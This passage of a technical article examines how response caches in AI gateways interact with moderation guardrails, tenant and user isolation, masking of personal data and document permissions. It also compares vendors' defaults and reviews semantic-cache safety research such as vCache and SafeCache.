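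Software faults matter for the same reason. Before 3.10.5, API7's AWS plugin could silently cut off text that exceeded Amazon's length limits, so it checked only part of some long prompts. Before 3.10.8, the Aliyun plugin skipped its final check on a streamed answer if the model's response contained no usage figures. An upgrade fixes the plugin but does not necessarily empty the cache. According to the notes for 3.10.7, entries from before the upgrade remain valid for most request formats. Keeping them saves money, but anyone who upgrades to get a moderation fix should clear the stored answers as well. With the default cache lifetimes, most of the exposure would end within a day anyway.

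### How nr-llm stored secrets that its callers never saw

API7 runs its steps in an order that lets cached answers skip checks. The first design of nr-llm ran its output check on every non-streaming text answer, including cached ones, but it saved the text before checking it.

On 18 July 2026, Netresearch accepted a design for a guardrail that inspects model answers. The guardrail can allow an answer, redact part of it, request a new one from the model, send the answer to a person for approval, or deny it. One of the two guardrails included in the software masks text that looks like an API key or another secret.

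The software uses nested middleware, in which each layer calls the next and handles the answer on its way back. A higher number means a layer further from the model. The original order, from the outside in, was:

| Layer | Priority | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | 115 | checks the answer |
| Telemetry | 110 | records whether the model provider succeeded |
| Idempotency | 105 | saves results so that a repeated call gets the same one |
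| Cache | 100 | stores answers for reuse |

An idempotency layer is another kind of response cache, although operators may not think of it as one. If an application loses its connection before it receives a response and sends the request again, the layer returns the first result, so the company does not pay for a second model call.

Suppose the model copies an access key into its answer. Under the original order:

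1. The request travels inwards through all four layers to the model. The guardrail does nothing yet, because it checks only answers.
2. The model returns an answer that contains the key.
3. The answer travels outwards. The idempotency layer saves it, with the key intact, for 24 hours.
4. The telemetry layer records a successful call.
5. The guardrail masks the key, and the caller receives the masked text.

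A developer who saw only the caller's responses would conclude that the guardrail worked. If the caller repeated the request, the idempotency layer would return the saved text through the guardrail, which would mask the key again. But anyone who could read the storage could see the key, and Netresearch notes that the storage might be a backend shared with other systems. The ordinary cache at 100 was also inside the guardrail, but Netresearch mentions unredacted text only in the idempotency layer's storage.

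#### The correction

A day later, Netresearch moved the guardrail from 115 to 90, inside both storage layers. The answer now reaches the guardrail first, so those layers can save only the masked version. If the guardrail denies an answer or sends it for approval, it raises an exception (an error that interrupts processing) before either layer can store anything.

The move also fixed the guardrail's retry option. In the guardrail's original position, a retry went through the idempotency layer, which had just saved the first answer. The layer returned that answer, so the guardrail received the text it had already rejected. From position 90, a retry reaches the model.

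Netresearch had put the guardrail outermost to keep its statistics accurate. If the guardrail is inside the telemetry layer, the exception it throws when it denies an answer passes through that layer and can look like a failure by the model provider, even though the denial is a policy decision. With the guardrail outside, the telemetry layer has finished before any exception occurs. The corrected version labels the guardrail's exceptions so that the telemetry layer can still record the call as successful.

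In its new position inside the storage layers, the guardrail does not run on cache hits. If Netresearch added a rule for a new type of key, an answer saved earlier could still contain one, which the old order would have masked on delivery. The new order is still clearly better for secrets, because masking them before storage hides them from everyone, while masking them on delivery hides them only from people who go through the gateway. A system that needs both protections can run one output check inside the storage layers and another outside them.

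#### What the correction left uncovered

The guardrail checks only answers, so a password that a user pastes into a question reaches the model provider unscreened. Reordering the layers would not be enough to add an input check. nr-llm keeps the prompt in the innermost function, which calls the model, and leaves it out of the information passed between layers, so no layer can inspect it. Netresearch lists input checks as separate, later work.

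The guardrail does not screen streamed answers, because nr-llm sends them along a path that bypasses the middleware. That path also bypasses the idempotency and cache layers, so neither stores the unscreened text, but the reader still receives it. The guardrail also does not check embeddings, image analysis or raw data. The correction therefore protects only complete text answers.

### Who sets the order in other gateways?

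API7 moved its check so it could read decoded text, and Netresearch placed its guardrail to keep provider statistics accurate. Both decisions were reasonable, but they also changed what a cache could store or release. Whether an operator can prevent such a side effect depends partly on who sets the order of checks and caching.

In API7 Gateway and APISIX, the developers assign default priorities to the steps, so an upgrade can reorder them even if the operator changes no settings. In products where the operator lists or places the steps, an upgrade is less likely to move them, but the operator can put them in the wrong order.

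| Gateway | Input check before lookup? | Output check before store? | Any check on a hit? | Who sets the order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API7 Gateway 3.10.2, AWS plugin | yes | plugin had no output check | input check | API7's defaults |
| API7 Gateway 3.10.3 onwards and APISIX 3.18.0, moderation plugins above | no | not documented | no | developers' defaults |
| nr-llm, original order | no input check | no | output check | Netresearch |
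| nr-llm, corrected order | no input check | yes | no | Netresearch |
| WSO2's API Platform gateway | if the guardrail is listed before the cache | if the guardrail is listed after the cache | input check, if listed before the cache | operator |
| Microsoft's Azure API Management | if placed before the lookup | if placed before the store step | input check placed before the lookup; output check placed after the store step | operator |

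The entry for Azure's output check on hits assumes that its LLM cache resumes processing at the same point as its ordinary web cache.

Google's Apigee also lets the operator control the order. The operator attaches the cache lookup to the request flow and the cache store to the response flow, and can decide which checks come before each. An operator who adds Model Armor, Google's screening service, also chooses where it runs. If its prompt check comes after the lookup, Apigee searches the cache before the question has been screened.

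In Zuplo, a cache hit answers the request, and policies later in the chain do not run. Zuplo recommends placing the cache after the budget and cost policies so that hits still count towards an application's limits. Input checks should also come before the cache, because a hit would otherwise skip them. Their position matters more when matching is loose, because more new questions then receive an old answer. Zuplo's default similarity threshold is 0.8, compared with 0.95 in APISIX.

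Higress, an open-source gateway that Alibaba started, orders its steps by phase first, then by priority number, as APISIX does. According to its *AI Cache* page, the cache runs in the authentication phase with priority 10, so a check with priority 300 in a later phase would still run after the cache.

#### Keeping selected requests out of the cache

An operator who cannot change the order can often exclude sensitive requests from the cache. In APISIX, the operator chooses a request header and value, and the gateway neither reads from nor writes to the cache for requests that match. Higress has a fixed header for the same purpose, `x-higress-skip-ai-cache: on`.

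These headers work well when a trusted application adds them, but if the user's own software controls them, the user can avoid a fresh check by leaving them out. If every request on a route needs a fresh check, it is safer to disable the cache for that route or have a trusted component add the header before the request reaches the cache.

Kong, another widely used gateway, can follow caching instructions in the model service's response headers. Kong's *AI Semantic Cache* warns that most AI services always send `no-cache`. With those services, the header can't single out sensitive answers, and turning the setting on makes the gateway always bypass its cache. No stored answer can then skip a check, but the operator gets no benefit from caching. Kong recommends considering the setting only for self-hosted models whose response headers the operator controls.

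## How can a cached answer reach the wrong customer?

Bypass rules protect only the requests that an operator thought to exclude from the cache. On any other request, a cache hit can give one person an answer that the model wrote for someone else. When the gateway compares cache keys, it is therefore deciding whether a person is authorised to read an answer.

tianpan.co compares the cache key to the part of a database query that restricts the results to one user's rows. Engineers review that part of a query as a security control. According to the blog, they rarely review cache keys in the same way, because most companies treat caching as a way to save money and leave it to the performance team.

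### Building a key field by field

Suppose a payroll company runs one assistant for many client companies, including Alder and Birch. Each client is a tenant, and the assistant can look up pay records. The simplest exact cache would hash only the normalised request. A safer one hashes more fields:

key = hash(request, model and settings, system prompt, tenant, role, user, policy version)

| Field | What can go wrong without it |
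|---|---|
| Normalised request | Two different questions get the same answer. |
| Model and settings | A client that pays for a stronger model gets a weaker model's answer. |
| System prompt | Birch gets an answer written under Alder's instructions, which may quote Alder's internal rules. |
| Tenant | Birch asks "What is our wage bill this year?" and gets Alder's figure. |
| Role | An employee asks for the engineers' pay bands and gets an answer meant for managers. |
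| User | Someone asks "How much leave do I have left?" and gets a colleague's balance. |
| Policy version | The gateway returns an answer that the current rules forbid. |

The tianpan.co author reports seeing tenant, role and user failures in production at three unnamed teams. In the simplest, which the author saw twice, one user asked "show me my open tickets" and received another user's list.

The tenant field is necessary even with a user ID, because Alder and Birch may both have a user called "jsmith". If the gateway joins the values without a separator, user 23 of tenant 1 and user 3 of tenant 12 both become "123". A separator that cannot occur inside the values prevents this. Azure adds no separator when an operator partitions its cache by several values, so one is worth adding to the expression.

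Narrower cache partitions produce fewer hits. Suppose 40 people at four clients ask the same question a total of 100 times before the stored answer expires. One shared cache requires one model call and gives 99 hits. A partition for each client requires 4 calls and gives 96 hits, while a partition for each user requires 40 and gives 60. Everyone can share an answer about public holidays, but answers about leave balances need a partition for each user. tianpan.co recommends separating users by default and sharing answers only after someone has reviewed the decision.

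#### Request fields that the key ignores

A gateway can make a cache key by hashing the whole request or only the fields on a list. Hashing the whole request is safer when a model provider introduces a new field, because the new field changes the key. With a list, requests that differ only in that field share a key until a developer adds the field. CodSpeed's *fix(caching): add Responses API params to cache key allow-list*, a performance report on a merged LiteLLM change, suggests that LiteLLM's list was missing fields from OpenAI's Responses API.

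API7 had a similar gap outside the request body. Its gateway treats a JSON request that fits none of the AI formats it recognises as "passthrough". The cache key for these requests originally left out the HTTP method, the address and the query string. Two requests with the body `{"task": "summarise October"}` could therefore share a key even if one went to `/reports?client=alder` and the other to `/reports?client=birch`. API7 added all three to the key in versions 3.9.20 and 3.10.7, and APISIX has included them since version 3.19.0. The keys for other request formats did not change.

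#### Identity in a semantic cache

A semantic cache cannot rely on vector similarity to keep tenants apart. Alder and Birch can ask about their wage bills in exactly the same words, and even if the gateway added each company's name to the text, the two vectors would still be close. The tenant, role and user must match exactly, and the gateway should compare meanings only among entries where they do. In one AWS approach, each stored conversation has a user tag, and the search covers only entries with the current user's tag.

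The filter should run before the search. Suppose Birch sends a request and the cache retrieves only the nearest entry, as APISIX does by default. The nearest entry belongs to Alder, with a similarity of 0.99, and Birch has its own entry at 0.97. With no filter, Birch gets Alder's answer. If the filter runs after the search, it rejects Alder's entry and the lookup misses, even though Birch had a usable answer in the cache. If the filter runs first, the search finds Birch's entry.

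TrueFoundry, another gateway vendor, compares only the last message by meaning. It says its gateway hashes the model, temperature, system prompt, earlier messages and tenant ID, all of which must match exactly. This would also stop the two people who asked "How do I turn it off?" after different conversations from sharing a cached answer. Kortam's *Semantic Caching on Valkey and AWS ElastiCache* explains that LiteLLM's semantic cache for the Valkey database likewise tags each entry with the scope of its cache key.

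Turning on semantic matching can also remove protection an operator had by accident. Suppose the payroll company identifies each client only in the system prompt, with a line such as "You are the assistant for Birch". APISIX's exact cache hashes the whole prompt, so Birch and Alder get different cache keys. Its semantic cache leaves system prompts out of the comparison by default. If the operator turned it on, Birch's question about its wage bill would match Alder's, and Birch would get Alder's answer.

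### Who shares answers by default?

| Gateway | Who can share an answer by default | Setting that narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| API7 Gateway and APISIX | everyone using the same route | `include_consumer` or `include_vars` |
| Azure API Management | callers in general, as the partition is optional | `vary-by` |
| LiteLLM | everyone sending the same model, messages and parameters | a namespace |
| Alibaba Cloud's AI gateway | everyone whose last message matches | a key prefix |
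| Zuplo | everyone using the same app | none for requests that Zuplo links to an app |
| TrueFoundry | one user or virtual account | a further namespace |

Apache APISIX warns that consumers who share a route can receive each other's cached answers. A consumer is a caller that the gateway recognises, often an application, and a route is an address on the gateway together with its settings. In API7's *AI Cache Configuration*, `include_consumer` is off and the list of extra variables is empty. APISIX's own cache recipe turns `include_consumer` on. Separate routes don't share answers unless the operator allows it.

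The open default makes sense for a bot that answers common questions, because its cache is meant to be shared. But for APISIX's general web cache, the developer shreemaan-abhishek proposed the opposite default, a setting that adds the caller's identity to the cache key unless the operator turns it off or the key already contains an identity. An operator who forgets the setting would then lose some cache hits instead of exposing data.

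Azure's `vary-by` expression is optional, and Microsoft advises operators to fill it with user or group identifiers to control users' access to each other's cached answers. According to a guide on the documentation host Mintlify, LiteLLM's cache key contains the model, the messages, the other request parameters and a namespace if the operator has set one. The sample status report in LiteLLM's own documentation shows no namespace.

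Alibaba Cloud's caching plugin takes its default key from the last message, and the company suggests prefixes such as `tenant-a-cache` to separate tenants. The prefix is a fixed setting, not taken from the request, so each tenant presumably needs its own copy of the plugin's configuration.

Zuplo partitions its cache by app ID and uses its namespace option only when the gateway cannot identify an app. This guarantees that no app reads another's cached answers, and an operator cannot weaken that guarantee by mistake. TrueFoundry has the strictest default in the table, tying every cache entry to the user or virtual account that made the request.

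### When all customers use one subscription

A partition protects customers only if the gateway can tell them apart. In Azure API Management, a subscription is a set of access keys for calling an API, and Microsoft's example partitions the cache by subscription ID. If the payroll company's application uses one subscription for all its clients, every request has the same ID, so Alder and Birch share a partition.

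*Azure API Management as an AI Gateway Instructions*, a guidance file for AI coding assistants, warns that users on a shared subscription can receive each other's answers. Reviewers can easily miss this mistake because the configuration does partition the cache by subscription, and a test with two subscriptions would pass. A test can catch it by sending the same question from two customers of the same application and checking whether the second response is a cache hit.

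The same problem can occur in other gateways. Zuplo separates its cache by app, but the users of one app share a partition. APISIX's `include_consumer` separates the cache by consumer, so it does not separate Alder from Birch if the payroll application is a single consumer. TrueFoundry would have the same problem if the application made every call through one virtual account.

To fix this, the application has to tell the gateway which customer is asking. In APISIX, the operator can add a header such as `X-Tenant-Id` to the cache key through `include_vars`. As with bypass headers, a trusted component must set this header, or someone at Birch could write "alder" and read Alder's cached answers. Requests without the header are also a risk because they may all have the same empty value and share a partition. On routes that handle private data, rejecting these requests or keeping them out of the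 cache is safer.

### When the gateway overwrites the caller's identity

A gateway can receive the right identity and lose it before it computes the key. This can happen when the gateway has its own credential for the model service:

1. An employee at Birch sends a question with a token that identifies them in the `Authorization` header.
2. The gateway checks the token.
3. The gateway replaces the token with its own, which the model service accepts.
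4. The cache computes its key from the `Authorization` header.

By step 4, every request carries the gateway's token, so the operator's rule for separating users puts them all in one partition. The usual monitoring will not reveal the problem, because more sharing raises the hit rate and lowers the bill, which both look like improvements.

The Azure instructions fix this by saving the validated token in a variable at step 2 and building the cache key from the token's subject, the field that identifies the user. This also works better than hashing the whole token, because users regularly get new tokens and each new one would cause cache misses.

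The suggested expression falls back to the subscription ID if the gateway has not saved a user token. That is reasonable when all users of a subscription are allowed to see the same answers. If a route returns private answers but also accepts requests without a user token, those requests would share a cache partition with others from the same subscription, so skipping the cache would be safer.

A confirmed flaw in LiteLLM shows how a gateway can misidentify a user. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-390* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a cache that stored the identities and permissions of signed-in users, not model answers. The cache used only the first 20 characters of a user's token as the key.

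Those characters often contain no information about the user. The tokens use base64, which encodes 6 bits in each character, so 20 characters hold 120 bits, or 15 bytes. A typical token begins with the text `{"alg":"RS256",`, which names the signing method and is exactly 15 bytes long. All tokens that begin this way have the same first 20 characters.

An attacker without an account could therefore make up a token that began with the same characters as a real user's, match that user's cached entry and take over their identity and permissions. The flaw affected only installations that had turned on this type of sign-in, which is off by default. Version 1.83.0 fixed it by hashing the whole token. Partitioning the response cache by user would not have helped, because the gateway would have placed the attacker in the victim's partition.

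### When masking makes two prompts identical

Masking personal data before the lookup keeps it out of the cache key and away from an outside embedding service. It can also remove the only difference between two customers' requests. Suppose Jane and Bob both write to a support assistant:

- "I can't log in. My email is jane@example.com."
- "I can't log in. My email is bob@example.com."

After masking, both messages read "I can't log in. My email is [EMAIL_1]." An exact cache would have given the originals different keys, but the masked versions have the same key. tianpan.co describes a similar collision without masking, in which a semantic cache matches two such messages and sends Bob a reply containing Jane's password reset link.

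Bob may receive Jane's email address if the gateway restores masked values before it caches the answer. Suppose the model answers Jane's question with "We have sent instructions to [EMAIL_1]." If the gateway restores her address and then stores the answer, a cache hit sends Bob "We have sent instructions to jane@example.com."

The gateway should store the answer with the placeholder still in it. On every cache hit or miss, it should fill the placeholder from the current request before delivering the answer. Jane and Bob then each get their own address, even though both answers come from the same cache entry. In a nested chain, the layer that masks and restores values therefore belongs outside the cache. The gateway must also keep a separate list of original values for each request.

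Masking values before the cache lookup can fail when the answer depends on those values. "Does Ana earn more than Ben?" and "Does Ben earn more than Ana?" both become "Does [NAME_1] earn more than [NAME_2]?" because the names are numbered in the order they appear. If the model looked up the two salaries to answer the first question, even an exact cache can return the wrong answer to the second.

Realistic stand-ins, which PayPal's gateway can use, cause a different problem. Suppose the gateway replaces Jane's name with "Maria Keller" and Bob's with "Tom Reed". An exact cache misses because the prompts differ, but a semantic cache may match them and return Jane's cached answer, which mentions Maria Keller, to Bob. Maria Keller is not in Bob's list of replacements, so the gateway leaves the name in place and Bob reads about a person who does not exist.

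Restoring values in the right place also cannot protect information the assistant gets from other sources. If the assistant used Jane's account number to look up her recent orders, the stored answer contains those orders as ordinary text. The gateway then needs to include Jane's user ID in the cache key. If it has no user ID, it could add a keyed hash of the original personal data, which uses a secret to turn the data into a code that others cannot easily reverse. Jane's and Bob's cache keys would then differ without containing their raw addresses.

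### When someone loses access to a document

Many assistants search a company's private documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search selects passages that the user is allowed to read, and the model writes its answer from them. If the cache comes before this search, a cache hit skips the search and its permission check.

Suppose Alder's finance team shares a cache partition. On Monday, one member asks which offices will close, and the assistant answers from a confidential plan. On Tuesday, another member, Priya, loses access to the plan. On Wednesday, she asks the same question for the first time, and the cache returns Monday's answer. A separate partition for each user would have prevented this, because Priya's would not have contained the answer. Users who lose access could still get their own old answers again, but that reveals less.

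Some applications search the documents themselves and send the passages to the gateway as part of the request. The permission check then runs every time, even when the answer is cached. If an exact cache hashes the whole request, leaving out a passage the customer can't access changes the key, so the cache won't return an answer that was stored with that passage. A semantic cache that compares only the user's question can still return that answer.

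Clearing cached answers when documents change does not solve the permission problem. Cloudflare's *Similarity cache* describes a cache for its document search service that keeps answers for 48 hours by default. The service links each answer to the passages behind it and clears the answer if any of them change or disappear. A correction to Alder's plan would therefore clear the answers based on the corrected passages. Removing Priya from the list of readers changes no passage, and Cloudflare does not list permission changes among the events that clear an answer. An operator can clear the whole cache by hand, which changes an internal key so that new questions no longer find the old answers.

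tianpan.co recommends storing more information with each answer, including the user, the permissions and the document versions behind it. The company can then delete the affected entries when someone loses access. But deletion alone leaves a gap. If the model is still writing when the deletion runs, the gateway stores the answer afterwards and the new entry survives.

A check at delivery closes most of that gap. On each cache hit, the gateway looks up the documents behind the answer and confirms that the current user may read all of them. This adds a few permission lookups but avoids the document search and the model call. The Zanzibar paper explains why the lookups must use current permissions. The check stops Priya's leak, but a user with access to more documents than the original asker may still get an answer that leaves out something they could have read.

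### What happened at ChatGPT in March 2023?

In the best-documented case of a cache layer exposing one AI user's data to another, a software fault exposed ChatGPT users' account data and conversation titles. OpenAI cached user information in Redis, a fast data store, so that its servers did not need to query the main database for every request. The servers shared a pool of connections to Redis through the open-source library redis-py.

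Each connection worked like two queues, with requests going in and replies coming out in the same order. The fault occurred when a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment:

1. A server asked Redis for Ana's data.
2. The server cancelled the request before it had read the reply.
3. The connection went back to the pool with Ana's reply still waiting.
4. Another request used the connection to ask for Ben's data and read Ana's reply.

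Usually the reply was the wrong type and caused an error. Sometimes it was the type the server expected, and Ben saw Ana's data. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests, which made the fault more common.

Some users saw the titles of other people's conversations, and possibly the first message of a new one. The fault may also have exposed payment-related information for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period. This information included names, email and payment addresses, card types and expiry dates, and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believed far fewer people had their data shown to someone else, because that required another subscriber to open a particular email or account page during that time.

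A better cache key would not have prevented the ChatGPT fault, because the server requested Ben's data under Ben's key and the connection delivered the reply to a different request. With a bad key, every component works as designed, and the same two requests collide every time. But the ChatGPT fault depended on timing, so testers would have struggled to reproduce it.

OpenAI fixed the library and added a check that the data returned by Redis belongs to the user who requested it. A gateway can protect its response cache in the same way by storing the tenant and user in each private entry and comparing them with the current caller after reading the entry. This also catches some bad cache keys, if the gateway takes the caller's identity from the validated token and not from the header it later overwrites.

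### Are there confirmed cases from 2025 or 2026?

As of early December 2026, no operator appears to have publicly confirmed that a response cache gave one customer another customer's model answer in 2025 or 2026. The LiteLLM flaw is confirmed, but it involved cached identities rather than cached answers, and the OSV entry contains no report of exploitation.

The closest public report concerns the Claude API on 5 June 2026. According to cside's *AI API security* (2026), some users said they had received answers to other people's prompts. cside, which sells browser security software, relied on screenshots and users' reports, and says these are consistent with a leak between customers but do not confirm one. Anthropic's notice described elevated errors across several models and did not mention exposed data, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June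 5 Service Disruption* (2026). Even if the users' reports are accurate, the cause could have been a router or a reused connection instead of a cache.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such leaks are rare. A leaked answer appears in the logs as an ordinary cache hit, and the person who receives it may not realise that it belongs to someone else. tianpan.co recommends logging both the current user's permissions and the permissions under which the gateway stored the answer. An operator could then search for hits where the two differ, without waiting for a customer to complain.

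## Can a screened answer be unsafe for the next question?

An answer can contain no private data, pass every safety check and still be dangerous for the next person. Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy's public assistant, which uses a semantic cache, "Can I take ibuprofen with paracetamol?" The model replies, "Yes, most adults can safely take them together." The output check rightly allows this answer, and the gateway stores it. Another customer then asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" Taking ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner, raises the risk of serious bleeding. But the questions differ by only one word, so a loose semantic cache may return the stored "yes".

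Other small changes can have the same effect:

| What changed | Stored question and answer | New request | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A negation | "Which painkillers are not safe in late pregnancy?" "Ibuprofen and naproxen." | "Which painkillers are safe in late pregnancy?" | The customer gets a list of drugs to avoid. |
| The person | "How much can she take?", about an adult | The same words, about a child | The child gets an adult dose. |
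| An authorisation | A son asks what his father takes, with his father's consent. | The son asks again after his father withdraws consent. | The son reads a private record. |
| A tool result | "Is my prescription ready?" "Yes, you can collect it." | The customer asks again after a pharmacist finds an error. | The customer comes to collect the wrong medicine. |

In the last two rows, even an exact cache returns the old answer unless its key contains the consent or the prescription's status.

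### Why a negation barely changes the similarity

Embedding models learn a word's meaning from the words around it, and a sentence and its opposite use nearly the same words. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) uses this to explain why "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have similar vectors.

A change is even harder to detect in a long text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compared two versions of a long sentence about research grants, one with the phrase "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. A cache with a threshold of 0.97 would reject the paraphrase and accept the contradiction.

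Most of the general-purpose embedding models in *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) failed a similar test, in which a paraphrase of a headline should have scored much higher than its negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* used extra training to improve a model's results on negation tests, while its general performance stayed about the same.

### Can one threshold separate safe reuse from unsafe reuse?

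A threshold works only if every question that can safely reuse an answer scores higher than every question that can't. *Similarity Is Not Validity* points out that if an unsafe question scores 0.98 and a safe one 0.96, any threshold that accepts the safe question also accepts the unsafe one.

The same paper replayed three large sets of prompts through a cache with a similarity threshold of 0.90. Only 15.8% of the hits were valid for chatbot prompts, 14.2% for web searches and 53.3% for classification tasks. Most of the invalid hits were probably unhelpful rather than dangerous. Similarity scores differ between embedding models, so 0.90 may be stricter with another model.

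Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *vCache*, found that the scores of correct and incorrect hits overlapped heavily across 45,000 classification prompts. The best threshold also varied widely from one stored prompt to another. Their cache, vCache, therefore learns a separate threshold for each stored prompt. It sometimes calls the model even when it has a match, compares the new answer with the stored one, and uses the results to estimate the probability p that the stored answer is still correct. The operator chooses a maximum error rate δ, and vCache calls the model with a probability of at least

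((1 − δ) − p) / (1 − p).

If δ is 1% and p is 95%, this is 0.04 / 0.05, or 80%. The cache answers the other 20% of requests and is right 95% of the time, so the overall accuracy is 80% + 19% = 99%. In the experiments, vCache stayed within its error limits, and on chatbot prompts it made up to 26 times fewer errors than fixed thresholds.

This limit is less useful for safety because p depends only on the similarity score and the stored prompt's history. Suppose 100 people ask the same question and the stored answer suits all but one, who mentioned taking warfarin earlier in the conversation, outside the text that the cache compares. Then p is 99%, and the formula requires no model calls (vCache adds a margin for small samples, which this example ignores). The cache gives all 100 people the stored answer, which meets its 1% error target but could harm the person taking warfarin.

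vCache also measures agreement with the model, not whether the model is right. *Many Steps into One* (2026) built a similar cache for a task that its model usually got wrong, and 62–92% of the cache's hits were wrong too.

Better embedding models may not solve the problem, and the usual way of choosing them can mislead. Benchmarks typically score how well a model ranks matching pairs above non-matching ones, but a cache must apply one cut-off to every question. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* tested 9 embedding models and 10 rerankers, which read two questions together and score how well they match. It scored each model on ranking and on how accurate its hits were as the cache answered more requests. A perfect model would have scored about 0.81 on the second measure.

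ColBERTv2.0 had the lowest ranking score of the rerankers, 0.515, but the highest hit-accuracy score, 0.403. Another reranker scored 0.748 for ranking and only 0.171 for hit accuracy. Hit accuracy is a strict measure because it counts a hit as correct only if the cache finds the one question paired with the request in the test data. Even so, operators should test a model at the threshold they plan to use. API7 recommends including pairs that differ in a negation, a name, a date, a permission level or one small qualifier.

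### When two assistants share an answer

Some settings remove the difference between two requests before the cache compares them. One is Azure's option to ignore system messages, which is off by default but recommended by Microsoft. In the example in Microsoft's setup guide, the option is on, the maximum distance is 0.15 and the cache is partitioned by subscription.

Suppose the pharmacy copies these settings and runs two assistants through the same API and subscription. The staff assistant's system message says its readers are pharmacists and asks for exact doses. The public assistant's system message tells the model never to give a maximum dose and to refer people to a pharmacist.

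1. A pharmacist asks the staff assistant, "What is the maximum daily dose of codeine?"
2. The model gives the dose, and the gateway stores the answer.
3. A member of the public asks the other assistant the same question.
4. The gateway removes the system message and compares the questions. They are identical, so the distance is zero.
5. The public assistant returns the dose.

The rule against giving doses was only in the system message, and the model that would have followed it never ran. Microsoft's example caches answers for only 60 seconds, which limits the risk, but many operators will want to keep them longer to save more money.

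Turning the option off does not reliably fix this. The gateway then includes the system message in the text it embeds, but two assistants from the same company may share most of their instructions. A small change in a long text may barely affect the similarity, as the sentences about research grants show. Requiring an exact match on the system message, as TrueFoundry does, is safer. On Azure, an operator could add a hash of the system message, or a trusted identifier for the assistant, to the `vary-by` expression that partitions the cache.

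Other gateways let operators leave context out of the comparison. Apigee's lookup extracts and embeds the user's prompt, according to Google Cloud. WSO2's gateway compares the whole request body by default, but one example in its guide selects only the last message. Kong has separate options for ignoring system, assistant and tool messages. Ignoring tool messages could make a request containing "status: ready" match one containing "status: on hold".

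Kong's option to ignore system messages is off by default. However, according to Kong's documentation for version 3.9, the comparison uses one message from the chat history by default. If that is the latest message, the system message is presumably left out anyway.

### How SafeCache decides whether to reuse an answer

Pan and colleagues' SafeCache system uses similarity only to find a candidate answer. It then checks whether the facts that made the answer safe are still true.

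1. **Extract the conditions.** Fixed text rules list the conditions that the stored answer depends on, using the old question, answer and context. The same rules list the facts in the new question and context. They look for states (such as a permission or a tool result), the person or record involved, the required action (answer, ask for confirmation or refuse), whether the information is private, and other facts from the context.
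2. **Match the conditions.** SafeCache compares each old condition with every new one and keeps the highest similarity.
3. **Average the mismatches.** It subtracts each of these similarities from 1 and averages the results.
4. **Look for contradictions.** Separate rules look for direct conflicts, such as a permission that someone has since withdrawn. They check both the extracted conditions and the original text, in case the extraction missed something.
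5. **Calibrate the risk.** SafeCache uses labelled examples to find out how often reuse was unsafe at each level of mismatch.
6. **Choose a route.** It reuses the answer, sends it to a verifier (a language model that judges whether reuse is safe) or asks the main model for a new answer.

If the stored answer has M conditions and mᵢ is the best match for condition i, the mismatch in step 3 is

mismatch = (1/M) × Σ (1 − mᵢ).

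Suppose the answer about the father's medicines depends on ten conditions. Nine of them, such as the patient and the pharmacy, match at 0.95. The tenth is the father's consent, which he has withdrawn, and it matches at only 0.10. The mismatch is

(9 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.90) / 10 = 0.135.

Ten conditions that all matched at 0.865 would give the same average, so the average cannot distinguish ten slightly loose matches from nine excellent ones and a withdrawn consent. The actual mismatch could be even lower, because "consent given" and "consent withdrawn" share a word. If they matched at 0.50, it would be only 0.095.

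Calibration can make the conflict look even less serious. Suppose 4% of the labelled examples with a mismatch near 0.135 were unsafe to reuse. SafeCache blends this rate with the mismatch, giving the mismatch more weight when there are few examples. If the mismatch gets a weight of 10%, the final risk is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.135, or about 0.05. An operator might well accept a 5% risk score for most requests, so a contradiction has to block direct reuse regardless of the score.

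SafeCache also calculates an uncertainty score, which rises when a condition's best match is weak or barely better than its second-best match. It reuses an answer directly only if the questions are similar enough, the risk and uncertainty are low enough, and no rule has found a contradiction. Less certain candidates go to the verifier until its call budget runs out, after which the model writes new answers.

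A contradiction does not always rule out reuse. If the two questions are similar enough, SafeCache can still send the candidate to the verifier, which reads both questions, both contexts and the stored answer. The gateway reuses the answer only if the verifier replies "valid". Any other reply, or a failed call, leads to a new answer.

### How well did SafeCache work?

Pan and colleagues tested SafeCache on the same 3,225 pairs of requests as the similarity-only caches. Most of the pairs came from four public datasets, and reuse was safe for 1,667 of the 3,225. A reviewer who was not shown the original answers agreed with 119 of the 120 labels checked.

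They split the data 20 times into parts for calibrating the risk, choosing the thresholds and testing, which produced 13,911 test decisions in total.

| Method | Requests with a safely reused answer | Unsafe share of reused answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of at least 0.70 | 43.4% | 21.2% |
| Similarity of at least 0.90 | 39.7% | 10.4% |
| Similarity of at least 0.95 | 38.6% | 6.0% |
| Similarity of at least 0.99 | 38.5% | 0.8% |
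| ContextCache, which also compares the conversations | 42.8% | 18.5% |
| SafeCache, safety first | 36.4% | 0.18% |
| SafeCache, balanced | 40.2% | 0.37% |
| SafeCache, more reuse | 40.9% | 0.42% |

SafeCache clearly beat ordinary thresholds such as 0.90 and 0.95, but its lead over the 0.99 threshold was small. In the "more reuse" setting, SafeCache returned 24 unsafe answers and 5,555 safe ones, compared with 44 and 5,235 for the 0.99 threshold. That difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The paper labels its 0.95 and 0.99 thresholds "vCache", but they are fixed, so the experiment did not test vCache's learned thresholds.

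Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 removed 296 of 340 unsafe hits but only 13 of 5,248 safe ones. It probably removed so few safe hits because many of the reusable questions in the test were almost identical. Real users reword their questions more, so the same threshold would probably remove many more of their safe hits.

The contradiction rules mattered most. Without them, the balanced setting's safe reuse fell from 40.2% to 31.9% of requests, and its unsafe share rose from 0.37% to 0.94%. The rules flagged 9,729 of the 13,911 candidates, but 3,169 of those flagged were safe to reuse. The verifier recovered about half of these safe candidates in the "safety first" setting.

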